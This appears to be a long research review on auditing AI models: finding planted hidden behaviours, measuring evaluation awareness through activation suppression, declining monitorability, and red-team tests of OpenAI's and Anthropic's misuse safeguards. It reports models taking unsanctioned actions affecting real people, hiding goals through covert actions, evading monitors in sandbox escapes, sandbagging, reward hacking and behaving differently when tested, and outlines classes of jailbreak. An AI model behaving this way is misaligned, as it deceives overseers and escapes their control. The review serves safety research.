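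Knowing only the trigger didn't help at all. The trigger was a user whose views would benefit one particular politician, and it's hard to imitate such a user without knowing which politician. Two hints can therefore help much more together than either does alone. But knowing both the trigger and the politician created a problem, because the prompts practically asked for the behaviour. In audits with Petri, the smallest trained model behaved loyally in 40% of runs and the untrained version in 70%. Swapping in other politicians' names gave a clearer test. The five methods drew loyal behaviour from the mid-sized model in 18% of replies for the right politician and 4% to 8% for four others.

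In *Who's the Evil Twin?*, Balappanawar, Vattikuti and colleagues (2025) gave hints to auditors who had to decide which of two similar models had a planted flaw. In a round with image classifiers, the flawed model mistook any picture containing a small red triangle for a truck. One method picked the right model 82% of the time without a hint, and every time when a hint led the auditors to look only at trucks. The same hint didn't help a method based on random noise, which picked correctly 58% of the time without it and 54% with it, compared with 50% for random guessing.

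Hints had mixed effects on audits of language models. One model had learned to promote a brand of detergent, and it invented companies named after the brand when given relevant prompts. Most attempts to find the cause inside the model failed, even with those prompts. In another round, a strong hint led the auditors to compare how well two models predicted various phrases, which revealed that one no longer knew about Harry Potter. Asking the models to audit themselves revealed nothing, even with the hint. In a round where a hidden system prompt caused the problem, the auditors extracted the whole prompt without any hint.

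Hints can also help auditors find behaviour that nobody planted. In *Audit tools of the trade*, Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues (2026) used GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.5 to audit ordinary models for three kinds of misbehaviour, including reward hacking, which here meant using unintended workarounds to complete impossible coding tasks. Giving auditors the abstract of a related benchmark and records of the target's behaviour on it raised the average score for reward hacking in all four pairings of auditor and target, in one case from 1.7 to 6.1 on a ten-point scale.

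When Slater and colleagues gave auditors the abstract without the records, it produced most of the same increase. A paragraph explaining what kind of situation to set up helped auditors more than detailed evidence of what this target had done. But the records had no such effect when the researchers framed reward hacking differently, and they made no consistent difference for the other two behaviours. An outside codebase meant to make the tests more realistic reduced the reward hacking that auditors drew out in two pairings, from 4.8 to 1.3 and from 3.9 to 1.8, possibly because it limited the situations the auditors thought of creating.

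### Reading the training data

An auditor with access to the training data can find a flaw without having to trigger it. Lamerton and Roger drew 100 random conversations from each set of training data, and Claude Haiku 4.5 rated each one from 1 to 5 for how concerning it was. The table covers the three sets with the smallest shares of loyal conversations.

| Loyal conversations in the data | Conversations rated 5 | Of these, actually loyal |
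| --- | --- | --- |
| 12.5% | 7 | 5 |
| 6.25% | 5 | 3 |
| 3.125% | 3 | 1 |

The counts are tiny, but an auditor can learn what to investigate from even one real example, which may also contain the name that the black-box methods depended on. The check probably missed many others, since a sample of 100 from the first set should contain 12 or 13 loyal conversations and only five got the top rating. These misses hardly matter if the aim is to discover that a problem exists, because the monitor could go on to read the rest of the data.

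This planted flaw was unusually easy to recognise in the training data because the conversations encouraged extreme acts such as political violence. Lamerton and Roger warn that an attacker could design training data to evade this kind of check, and cite research showing that models can pick up traits from examples that look innocent. Reading the data would also be less informative if the behaviour came from rewards during training rather than from examples.

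### What each kind of access added

| What the auditor gained | Study | Without it | With it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A helper to write and run prompts | Sheshadri and colleagues | 35.5% of runs | 51.6% to 58.0% |
| White-box tools, document-trained models with simpler concealment | Sheshadri and colleagues | 40.2% of runs | 46.9% |
| White-box tools, models with stronger concealment | Sheshadri and colleagues | Chat alone | 3.5 to 3.8 points lower |
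| Control over the reply's opening words | Cywiński and colleagues | Mostly denials or refusals | Over 90% on two tasks, little gain on the third |
| Fine-tuning and 80 more hours | Taylor and colleagues | 1 of 5 models correct | 2 of 5 |
| The beneficiary's name | Lamerton and Roger | 0 of 150 replies | 5 to 9 of 150 |
| Training data | Lamerton and Roger | – | 33% to 71% of top-rated conversations were loyal |
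| A hint to look at trucks | Balappanawar and colleagues | 82% correct | 100% |
| A benchmark's abstract and the target's record on it | Slater and colleagues | Average score of 1.7 | 6.1, in one pairing |

The rows use different measures, so the effect sizes aren't comparable. But the table suggests that knowing where to look can matter as much as deeper access to the model. With the white-box tools, the auditor had to work out which of the many details about the target were relevant, whereas the politician's name was a single fact from which the auditor knew what to ask.

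### Whether planted flaws resemble natural ones

Researchers usually plant a flaw with short, narrow training, which can leave unusually clear traces. Kocher and colleagues report Minder and colleagues' argument that this makes such models unrealistically easy to detect. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* describes a white-box method that relies on these traces, using the main direction in which fine-tuning changed the weights to isolate the planted behaviour.

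Cywiński and colleagues ran into this problem in an early draft, when they trained the models with secret words without mixing in unrelated conversations and the activation tools worked unrealistically well. After they added ten times as much unrelated material, the tools became largely ineffective when the auditor asked directly about the word. Kocher and colleagues also note that mixing in unrelated data weakens the older activation comparison. White-box tools may therefore look better in experiments with planted flaws than they would in audits of commercial models, whose training covers far more subjects.

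The training format can also favour black-box tools. Text completion with a helper worked best on models trained on documents. A model trained on documents about its own flaw may well repeat them when continuing a text, but models with natural flaws usually haven't been trained on such documents.

Other features make planted flaws harder to find than natural ones might be. AISI's model-makers tried to anticipate the auditors' methods and built the models to defeat them, which is more like what a dishonest developer would do than an accident of training. In a trial game with simpler models, the auditors identified one of two sandbagging models and flagged none of the sound ones. A model that decides on its own to sandbag might also reveal this in its reasoning trace, whereas Cedar and Oak could sandbag without reasoning about it.

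Planting a flaw can create other flaws by accident. Sheshadri and colleagues found that some of their models kept writing after the end of a reply and invented the user's next message. An error in the training data had caused this, so they retrained the affected models and repeated the experiments. Their agents may also find flaws that Llama had all along. The agents get no credit for these, although a real auditor would want to report them.

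The best way to settle the question is to try the same methods on natural flaws, as Kane and colleagues have begun to do. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open model, sometimes says it has run code when it hasn't. When they fine-tuned only 5% of its parameters, the model showed this behaviour at 64% of the level that full fine-tuning produced. The figure was 0% for two other behaviours, which a large search had found no sign of. The method also distinguished Gemma 3, which tends to express distress in long conversations, from two models that don't. Other researchers had already discovered both tendencies, so the results show that fine-tuning can confirm a natural flaw the auditor already suspects, which is easier than finding one nobody has thought of.

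### Whether stronger auditors would change the ranking

Claude Haiku 4.5 was a weak auditor by current standards, and much of the tool-to-agent gap seems to come from that weakness. A stronger model would probably make more use of text completion without a helper, and might have realised that a feature about programming competitions pointed to cheating on tests. Sheshadri and colleagues suggest that the helper may become less useful as agents improve. The ranking of black-box tools above white-box tools is therefore one of the least secure results in *AuditBench*.

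But a stronger auditor would also get more out of chat alone, so any tool might add less. Kurakin and colleagues saw this with attackers, where a prepared stock of strategies helped a weaker model far more than a stronger one. White-box tools could therefore rank higher even if every tool became less valuable.

Greater skill also helps less when the evidence is misleading. AISI's auditors had 160 hours and still judged all three sound models to be flawed, because prompting and transcripts gave similar results for flawed and sound models. A more skilled auditor might have trusted the probes on Cedar, but would still have needed a way to discount the double negatives. Training access produced a different kind of evidence, so its advantage seems more likely to persist with better auditors.

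The much stronger auditors in Slater and colleagues' experiments didn't produce consistent results either. When GPT-5.6 Sol tested for sycophancy, the same outside codebase lowered one target's scores and raised another's. A safety filter also blocked many of its attempts to test for harmful compliance, so the researchers excluded those results from their analysis.

Sheshadri and colleagues released their models and their agent, so other researchers can rerun the benchmark with a stronger auditor. The most informative cases would be the models trained on conversations with the stronger concealment, where no tool improved Claude Haiku 4.5's result by more than 2.1 points over chat alone.

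## Internal evidence when a model recognises a test

An audit is useful only if the model behaves roughly as it would outside the audit. Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is or may be in a test, makes that less certain. If a model declines to blackmail an executive because the emails look staged, its refusal is poor evidence of what it would do if they looked real.

Suppose a model recognises a share *a* of its test runs as tests, and misbehaves at rate *m₁* in those runs and *m₂* in the others. The tester observes

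$$a\,m_1+(1-a)\,m_2,$$

but ordinary use depends mostly on *m₂*. If the model recognises 96% of 1,000 runs and never misbehaves, only 40 runs bear directly on *m₂*. By the 3/*n* rule, 1,000 clean runs rule out failure rates above 0.3%, while 40 rule out only rates above about 7.5%.

That is the worst case. If the model behaves the same way whether or not it recognises the test, all 1,000 runs count. So a tester needs to know how often the model recognises tests and how much doing so changes its behaviour. Inside access helps most with the second question.

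### How often models recognise tests

The 96% in this example comes from UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). It is the share of runs in which a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. Considering the possibility is weaker than concluding it, so the 7.5% calculation doesn't directly apply to Mythos 5.2. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's findings, Google's Gemini 4 Argon was more explicit, writing in its reasoning that the evaluators were reading its chain of thought.

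Anthropic has a stricter measure, in which an investigator with interpretability tools reviews each audit transcript and a judge scores it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means the model internally treated the situation as a test and this shaped a substantive choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of Mythos 5.2's transcripts scored 6 or more.

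| Model | Measure | Share of runs or transcripts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Privately considered that it might be in a test | About 29% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Awareness shaped a choice | 32% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | Awareness shaped a choice | 35% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Awareness shaped a choice | 36% |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | Awareness shaped a choice | 43% |
| Claude Mythos 5.2, pre-release | Considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation (AISI) | 96% |

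The 29% average also obscures where the problem is worst. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, which includes the figure, notes that awareness rose sharply in tests of shutdown resistance and highly autonomous work. Results from these tests matter most for judging whether people could lose control of a model.

Counting a model's remarks about being tested is less reliable. Mythos Preview made about 30% more such remarks than Claude Opus 4.6. But the web page *Evaluation Awareness*, which summarises Anthropic's findings, attributes the increase mainly to more refusals and a new way of phrasing them, and reports no large change in how the model reasoned about tests.

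Anthropic withheld the full results of three extreme scenarios it tested on Claude Haiku 4.5, involving blackmail, murder and framing someone for a crime. In an explanation quoted by the blogger Simon Willison, Anthropic said the model had often remarked that the scenarios looked like tests. Anthropic expected that the model recognised them even when it didn't mention this, so the company didn't trust its behaviour to be representative.

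### How a suppression experiment works

Someone with access to a model's activations can try to make it stop recognising the test, then see whether it behaves worse:

1. The researcher runs the model on two sets of prompts, one that looks like tests and one that looks like real use.
2. The average difference between the two sets of activations gives a direction, *v*, associated with recognising tests. Labelled features from a sparse autoencoder can also serve as candidate directions.
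3. The researcher reruns the test and reduces the part of each activation that lies along *v*.
4. The researcher compares the rates of misbehaviour with and without the change.

If *h* is the activation and *v* has length 1, step 3 replaces *h* with

$$h' = h-\lambda\,(h\cdot v)\,v.$$

Setting λ to 1 removes that component completely.

The experiment needs a control because any interference with a model's activations can disrupt its behaviour. A common control is an equally large change along a random or unrelated direction. Suppose a model misbehaves in 5% of runs normally, 12% with the test direction suppressed and 9% with a random direction suppressed. Suppressing the test direction raises misbehaviour by 7 points, but suppressing a random direction raises it by 4, so only 3 points are attributable to the test direction.

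Editing the reasoning trace is a simpler version of the experiment. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, did this with OpenAI on the o3 model and measured covert actions, meaning attempts to pursue a goal while hiding it from the people in charge. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) gives the results.

| Change to o3's reasoning | Covert actions before | Covert actions after |
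| --- | --- | --- |
| Remove remarks about being tested | 13.2% | 24.2% |
| Insert such remarks | 24.5% | 18.6% |

Removing the remarks almost doubled the rate. The two rates without the remarks, 24.2% and 24.5%, nearly match, which is some evidence that the editing itself didn't cause the increase, although the two experiments may have used different runs. An ordinary customer can't do this experiment, because it requires permission to rewrite the model's reasoning and let the model continue from there.

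### What suppression did to Claude models

Anthropic published its first suppression results with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025. Apollo Research also tested the model and, according to Fortune (2025), couldn't rule out that test awareness partly explained its low rates of deception. Anthropic could go further because it had inside access. According to Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it’s being tested*, Anthropic found that representations of "fake or suspicious content" and "rationalism and AI safety" had grown stronger during training. They became active when the model read emails designed to trick it into blackmail. When researchers suppressed them, the model mentioned being tested much less often and in some cases misbehaved more.

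External evidence also suggested that awareness of being tested did not explain all of the model's improvement. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Sonnet 4.5*, points out that the model also improved in tests it could not have distinguished from real use. Anyone who can build such tests can make this argument without access to the model's activations. The argument shows that some of the improvement was real, but it can't measure how much awareness affected the results of tests the model did recognise.

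Anthropic ran the experiment again on Claude Opus 4.5, and later on Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview. Apollo Research reports that suppression somewhat increased certain forms of misaligned behaviour in the last two. In Mythos Preview, the increase was mostly in cooperation with misuse, with limited effect on deception and power-seeking. Suppression increased deception more in Claude Opus 4.7 than it had in earlier models. The system card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic's report on its pre-release tests, describes the behavioural effects of awareness so far as "only modest", even though the model's internal representations could largely distinguish tests from real use.

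A modest effect in percentage points may still matter. If suppression raises the rate of a dangerous behaviour from 0.1% to 0.3%, the change is only 0.2 points, but a developer who relied on the original test would have underestimated the risk by a factor of three. Such a change is also hard to detect, because distinguishing the two rates reliably would take several thousand runs of each version.

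According to cheema, the system card for Mythos 5.2, the newest model, gives little or no estimate of how much awareness of being tested changes the model's behaviour, or in which direction. The score of 43% shows that awareness often influenced a choice, but not whether the model would otherwise have chosen something worse.

### When believing in a test makes behaviour worse

In recent security incidents, models may have behaved worse because they believed nothing was real, whereas researchers usually worry that a model will behave better when it recognises a test. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a hacking exercise in which Claude Mythos 5 had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network, but also had internet access. In 9 of 43 runs, it took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations. Anthropic's *An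 alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four other incidents, in which Claude models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the AISI exercise in simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore recommend treating misbehaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

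If suppressing a model's awareness of the test reduced misbehaviour on such a task, the ordinary test would have overstated the danger. Newer models behaved better in these replays, and XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether this came from better training or from awareness of the test. If the newer models still behaved well with their awareness suppressed, the case for better training would be stronger.

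### What the transcripts missed

Suppressing a model's awareness of a test shows whether that awareness matters, while reading the activations can reveal awareness that the model never mentions. According to Apollo Research, Anthropic found unspoken awareness in 6.5% of cases and spoken awareness in 0.8% in one analysis of Mythos Preview. If the two groups don't overlap, someone reading the model's reasoning would have caught about one in nine of the cases where the model was aware. A tester who saw only the final replies would probably have caught fewer.

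*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes another way to read activations. The researchers train one copy of a model to describe an activation in ordinary language, and a second copy to rebuild the activation from that description. The more accurately the second copy rebuilds it, the more information the description must contain. During the audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, these descriptions revealed cases where the model seemed to believe it was in a test but didn't mention it. The researchers then checked the findings with other methods. Apollo Research cites a result in which such descriptions showed signs of test awareness 16% of the time although the model never expressed any, so reading the transcripts would have found none of these cases.

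Access to a model's internals is less of an advantage when misbehaviour leaves visible traces. Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5 reports that the model sometimes acted recklessly for a user's benefit, and that its activations indicated awareness that these actions were transgressive. An outsider could see the actions, while the activations helped determine whether the model had misunderstood what it was allowed to do. But Järviniemi and colleagues addressed much the same question by asking the model, which doesn't require access to its weights.

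Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) reports that models show a clear internal signal when they cheat to earn a reward, and that probes can detect it in real time. A careful reader of the code would also catch some of this cheating, so part of the probes' advantage may be that they can check far more runs than people can read.

Written reasoning is also becoming a less complete record. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, conclude that many of the properties that let monitors catch a misbehaving model are weakening, some faster than they expected. 凤凰网科技 reports several of AISI's measurements. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes without writing out any working, while the limit for earlier models was about 6 minutes. In the weakest of several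 simulated sandboxes, 45% of Mythos 5.2's escape attempts succeeded without alerting a monitor that saw only its actions, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The 45% figure excludes the 64% of runs in which Mythos 5.2, tested with its safeguards off, refused to try. OpenAI also found that its agents write noticeably less reasoning when told that a monitor is watching.

### How far to trust the internal evidence

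The main difficulty with suppression is that a direction may represent more than its label suggests. A model needs something like Sonnet 4.5's "fake or suspicious content" representation to notice a staged test, but also a fraudulent email or a user with a false cover story. If researchers suppress it and the model then helps a criminal, the model may have become worse at spotting deception in general, rather than just less likely to recognise the test. This could explain the rise in cooperation with misuse in Mythos Preview. Changing a random direction is a poor control because it wouldn't reduce the model's suspicion. A better check would be to suppress the same direction in ordinary tasks that require spotting fraud and see whether performance drops there too.

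The opposite error is also possible. A model may recognise tests in several ways, and suppressing one could leave the others intact. A small change in behaviour would then underestimate how much test recognition affects the model's behaviour.

Labels can mislead even when nobody changes the activations. Anthropic's system card for Mythos Preview warns that its emotion probes respond to any character in the text, including the user or a fictional person, so a reading may not describe the model's own state. In one example, features for faking and hiding negative states activated where the model wrote about "performing contentment", and Anthropic saw no clear sign that they reflected anything beyond the text. The Opus 4.5 card describes a related confusion between role-play and deception in the model's representations. An auditor who took such labels literally could conclude that a model was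 being deceptive when it was only writing a play about a liar.

Descriptions in ordinary language are easier to read but have the same weakness. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that their training rewards accurate reconstruction but doesn't directly reward faithful explanations. A fluent sentence about a model's suspicions could therefore be partly wrong, so their checks with other methods matter.

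Even perfect suppression would not make a contrived scenario realistic. Anthropic concludes in its *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card* that understanding how a model behaves in contrived tests probably won't give enough confidence about how it behaves in the real world. The company also wants to observe the model acting normally in fully realistic, high-stakes settings.

Developers are nonetheless relying more on these tools. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) explains that Anthropic's interpretability team has moved from trying to understand neural networks completely to work likely to improve safety within 6 to 18 months, partly because of concern that models will do more of their thinking without writing it down. Google DeepMind's interpretability team described a similar shift a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. Anthropic already runs monitors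 based on tools that translate activations into text, but Lindsey's team does not yet consider such tools reliable enough to be a primary defence.

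## Red-team reports on released systems

Companies sometimes give testers inside information about a product that is close to release, and a few have published the results. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) comes closest to a side-by-side comparison. It describes how three teams with different access attacked the safeguards against biological misuse. ChatGPT Agent, released in July 2025, could browse the web, run code and read files from services such as Google Drive. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the agent could help a novice cause severe biological harm, but took precautions as if it could.

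An attacker had to get past several safeguards. OpenAI trained the model itself to refuse dangerous requests. A fast classifier flagged biology-related content and passed it to a second model, the monitor, which reasoned about whether it belonged to a forbidden category. OpenAI also scanned conversations for misuse and banned offending accounts.

### Three teams

| | Specialists | FAR.AI | UK AISI |
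| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Testers | 16 experienced red-teamers with biosafety-relevant PhDs | An AI safety research organisation | A government team with expertise in red-teaming and biosecurity |
| Target | ChatGPT Agent before release, with early safeguards | ChatGPT Agent | At first, the o3 model with an earlier set of safeguards |
| Reported access | The product's web interface | Not specified | Prototypes, policy text and the monitor's reasoning |
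| Time | Not specified | 40 hours over two weeks | Four rounds of testing and patching |
| Result | 16 of 179 submissions above the risk threshold | 3 partial vulnerabilities | 7 universal attacks |

The specialists considered 110 of their 179 submissions unsafe. They thought the other 69 were safe but worth reviewing, including 25 where the model had been too cautious. For the 16 high-scoring submissions, OpenAI either fixed the problem or decided, on review, that its policy allowed the content. Testers who had read the policy would probably have sent in fewer examples of content it allowed.

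The three vulnerabilities FAR.AI found each defeated some but not all of the layers. AISI's seven attacks were universal, and they later also worked on early versions of ChatGPT Agent. OpenAI patched all seven and says that access to the policy text and the monitor's reasoning made vulnerabilities easier for AISI to find than they would be for malicious users.

Reading the monitor's reasoning could help a tester because it shows whether the monitor misunderstood a blocked reply or understood it and applied the policy correctly. A misunderstanding suggests a weakness to explore. The monitor caught only 83.8% of the harmful content in a deliberately difficult set of examples, so there were mistakes to learn from.

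### What differed apart from access

The team with the most inside information got the most impressive result, but almost everything else about the three tests differed as well.

The results are in different units, so it's unclear whether AISI found more than the specialists did. A submission is one or more conversations that together seem unsafe. One universal attack could produce dozens of high-scoring submissions, and the specialists' 16 could have come from 16 methods or from one.

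The goals differed too. The specialists' campaign was meant to find universal jailbreaks, but OpenAI told each participant to score as high as possible on a rubric of their choice, which gave them little reason to check whether a jailbreak worked on other requests. AISI looked for universal jailbreaks from the start, using queries that OpenAI supplied.

The teams also had different skills. All 16 specialists had tested OpenAI's safeguards before and were well qualified to recognise a dangerous answer. AISI's team combined biosecurity knowledge with technical expertise in attacking AI systems, which is probably more useful for getting past a monitor.

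Time is harder to compare because OpenAI gives hours only for FAR.AI, which spent 40. AISI may have had far longer, since it began in May 2025 and the product came out in mid-July. If a team finds complete attacks at a constant average rate, the 3/*n* rule that applies to queries also applies to hours. Forty hours without a complete attack then rules out (with 95% confidence) only rates faster than about one every 13 hours, and a slightly slower team could easily have found none.

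AISI's initial target was also different, and this could matter more than anything else. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about AISI's red-teaming, Davies reports how long the team took to break various systems. The time rose 40-fold between two models released six months apart, from about 10 minutes to over seven hours, though the team broke the first model with a public attack it already knew. On a single model, breaking the safeguards took about five hours for biological misuse and about 10 minutes for other kinds of harm. Models from different companies took from 30 minutes to five hours. If the same team's time can vary by a factor of 10 or more with the target, the change from o3 with early safeguards to ChatGPT Agent could hide a large benefit from access, or create the appearance of one.

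Patching also affected the count. A team that finds one universal attack on an unchanging system can keep using it and has little need for a second. OpenAI patched AISI's attacks between rounds, so the team had to find new ones. Four rounds would therefore tend to produce more distinct attacks than one long test, even with the same access.

Finally, OpenAI switched off account bans for AISI. This was a permission rather than information, but it may have helped the testers as much as the documents did. During the red-teaming, OpenAI ran two days of the testers' traffic through its normal enforcement process, and its staff banned every active tester's account. Having to keep replacing accounts would have slowed the testers, although real attackers would presumably be harder to spot because they could hide among ordinary users.

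Most of these differences favoured AISI. The main exceptions are that each round of patches made its job harder, and that the published count includes only attacks that later worked on ChatGPT Agent, so an attack that worked only on o3 wouldn't have counted. The comparison leaves open how much inside information helped. It may have helped enormously, or AISI may have found all seven attacks without it.

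### What the government testers found

Two months later, OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) gave a fuller account, crediting AISI with more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. The number is higher than seven partly because it also covers work on GPT-5, released in August, and partly because it isn't limited to universal attacks. Some reports led OpenAI to change the product's engineering, some to change how it enforced its policies, and others to train the classifiers further.

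One group of flaws lay in how OpenAI had connected the parts of the system, which let harmful content enter or leave without triggering moderation at all. The monitor's reasoning seems most likely to have helped testers with these flaws. From outside, content that bypassed the monitor looks the same as content it checked and allowed, but a tester with the monitor's records could notice that the bypassed content was missing from them.

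OpenAI said that malicious users "without this access and level of technical expertise" would have found some failures much harder to reach. This wording combines the two main explanations for AISI's success, access and expertise. If AISI succeeded mainly because of its expertise, an equally skilled criminal might have found the same failures through the ordinary product.

CAISI's work on ChatGPT Agent suggests that expertise can help testers a lot. The American team had early access, which helped it understand the system's architecture, but it red-teamed the released product. It found two security flaws that could have let an attacker take over the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on websites where they had logged in. CAISI first thought the flaws were useless to an attacker because of other protections. It then combined them with an attack on the agent itself, and the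 full sequence worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

OpenAI attributes this discovery to CAISI's combined knowledge of conventional security and AI. OpenAI doesn't mention policy text or monitor reasoning in its account of this test, although early access may have given CAISI an important head start. CAISI also used ChatGPT Agent to help look for the flaws, which any customer could have done.

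### Anthropic's account

Anthropic published a parallel account the same day of tests of the classifiers that guard models such as Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. Anthropic gave the testers unprotected models, safeguard designs and live classifier scores. It also gave them lists of specific prohibited requests and the criteria for judging the answers. It says this let them aim at valuable targets "rather than searching blindly for weaknesses".

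Anthropic supplied a sequence of models, starting with one that had no protection and adding progressively stronger safeguards. Testers could develop an attack against the unprotected model and then adapt it to the others, which let them work on the layers of safeguards one at a time. The layers might still interfere with each other, as they did in McKenzie and colleagues' experiment.

The unprotected models also helped score the results. A jailbreak can get past the classifiers and still produce a poor answer, because disguising the request can also confuse the model. Comparing the answer with an unprotected model's shows how much quality an attacker would lose.

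Government testers found several kinds of weakness, some before release and some after. The table lists each kind with the access most likely to have helped testers find it. The right-hand column is a guess, since Anthropic doesn't say which information led to which findings.

| What the testers found | Inside information that might have helped |
| --- | --- |
| Misleading text that made early classifiers overlook harmful content | Classifier scores |
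| A universal jailbreak that encoded harmful exchanges | Safeguard design |
| Simple ciphers and character substitutions | Probably none, since these are standard tricks |
| Universal jailbreaks using disguises tailored to Anthropic's defences | Safeguard design |
| A universal jailbreak from an automated system that improved a weaker one | Classifier scores |

The encoded jailbreak had the largest consequences. It led Anthropic to restructure its safeguards to address the whole class of weakness instead of patching the one attack. The automated system gives the strongest hint that scores help, because a program that improves attacks step by step needs a measure of which version is better. But Kurakin and colleagues' attackers showed that such programs can also build a score from behaviour that anyone can see.

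Anthropic also stresses the value of long collaborations, with daily contact at critical times. Testers who talk to the developer every day learn things that no document contains and get more practice. The knowledge and the practice probably both helped, but neither company's account makes it possible to separate their effects.

### Outsiders without this access

Bug bounties pay outsiders to report flaws. OpenAI opened one for ChatGPT Agent to researchers it had invited or selected from applicants. To win, they had to complete a series of steps related to biological misuse using a single jailbreak strategy. This goal is much closer to AISI's than the 16 specialists' goal was, so the number of successful entries would be a better number to compare with AISI's seven attacks, if both groups attacked the same version.

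Rewards have grown since then, at least for conventional security flaws. *OpenAI Expands AI Security Testing and Raises Bug Bounties* (Ticong, 2026) reports that OpenAI now pays up to nearly $172,000 for exceptional critical flaws and plans a concentrated period of testing with outside researchers.

Entrants in public contests such as LLMail-Inject and the one Nasr and colleagues ran had less inside information than AISI, but they also found many successful attacks.

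Outsiders can make up in numbers for what they lack in access. Suppose each of 500 contestants has a 1% chance of finding a particular flaw, while an insider has a 50% chance. If the contestants' chances are independent, the probability that at least one of them finds it is

$$1-0.99^{500} \approx 99.3\%.$$

The insider is 50 times better than any one contestant at finding the flaw, but the crowd is still much more likely to find it. Treating the contestants' attempts as independent is generous, however. If finding the flaw requires a fact that no outsider has, adding contestants doesn't help.

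Anthropic similarly values public bounties for the number and variety of reports, and expert teams for subtle attacks that require deep technical knowledge. Davies also observes that people on social media often break a new model soon after its release, but usually on subjects where the developer has invested little in safeguards. On well-defended subjects, even AISI needs hours to find a break. This roughly fits the theory, since inside information should matter least where failures are common.

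Some outsiders attack without an invitation and target more than the model. CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* reports that researchers from Hacktron, a small security firm in India, broke into OpenAI in 2026. Such attacks weaken the argument that only trusted testers will ever have inside information. OpenAI says real attackers would not have the monitor's reasoning or the details of its safeguards, but attackers could get this information by stealing it.

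### A private report that changed a judgement

Documents can also change an outside evaluator's conclusions without anyone attacking the system. In August 2026 Anthropic completed a report on the risk that its models would cause catastrophic harm by pursuing aims the company didn't intend. The evaluation group METR reviewed the internal version, and the public version, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), is redacted.

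Anthropic argued that the risk was low partly because its models probably lacked strong abilities to act covertly, and partly because monitoring, sandboxes and other safeguards would probably prevent catastrophic harm from many kinds of misbehaviour. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed, as their best guess, that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

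In one respect this is a better comparison than the ChatGPT Agent tests. The same reviewers could compare the public and private evidence, so differences in skill, goals and target don't affect the comparison. They also based the review solely on the internal report, with no special access to the models, so whatever changed their view of the monitoring was in the report's text.

But the examples came from Anthropic, which already knew about them. OpenAI learned something new about its own product from AISI's attacks, whereas METR, an outside group, learned from its reading something that Anthropic had chosen not to publish. That matters a great deal to anyone relying on the public report, but it isn't evidence that documents help testers discover unknown flaws. It also changed one part of the assessment but not the overall judgement that risk was low.

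METR had much more access for its later *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which drew on the private report and extensive other non-public data. METR again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, this time the risk from AI speeding up AI research. But it thought the models Anthropic had in mid-July could plausibly have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

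### Who tells the story

A single documented attack proves that a system was vulnerable, regardless of confounds. Claims about why the testers succeeded have much weaker support, and most come from companies with an interest in the answer.

OpenAI benefits if readers believe that its testers succeeded because of special access, since this makes the public product look harder to break. It also benefits from appearing open with governments. These incentives don't make its account false, but a company would want to say that malicious users would find attacks much harder whether or not it was true. That remark therefore deserves less weight than admissions that make the company look bad. The system card reports seven universal attacks, for example, and includes FAR.AI's warning that relying on the monitor could create a single point of failure.

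The testers' own account, the AI Security Institute's very short *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*, says that the companies gave the institute the in-depth access "necessary to carry out this work", including non-public tools and details of the safeguards. This is a stronger claim than OpenAI's, which is that access made the testing more efficient. The institute gives no figures and refers readers to the companies' posts for the lessons. It also depends on the companies' goodwill for future access, which gives it a reason to praise the arrangement.

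Selective publication is probably a bigger problem than the wording of the reports. Companies are more likely to write about collaborations that revealed serious, fixable flaws than about ones where months of extra access turned up nothing. Published reports would therefore make inside information look more useful than it usually is, even if each report were accurate.

The reports can also describe safeguards that have since changed. According to The Decoder, AISI took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5's safeguards against malicious hacking. OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times, but a configuration problem prevented AISI from checking the final version, so readers have only OpenAI's word that it was better.

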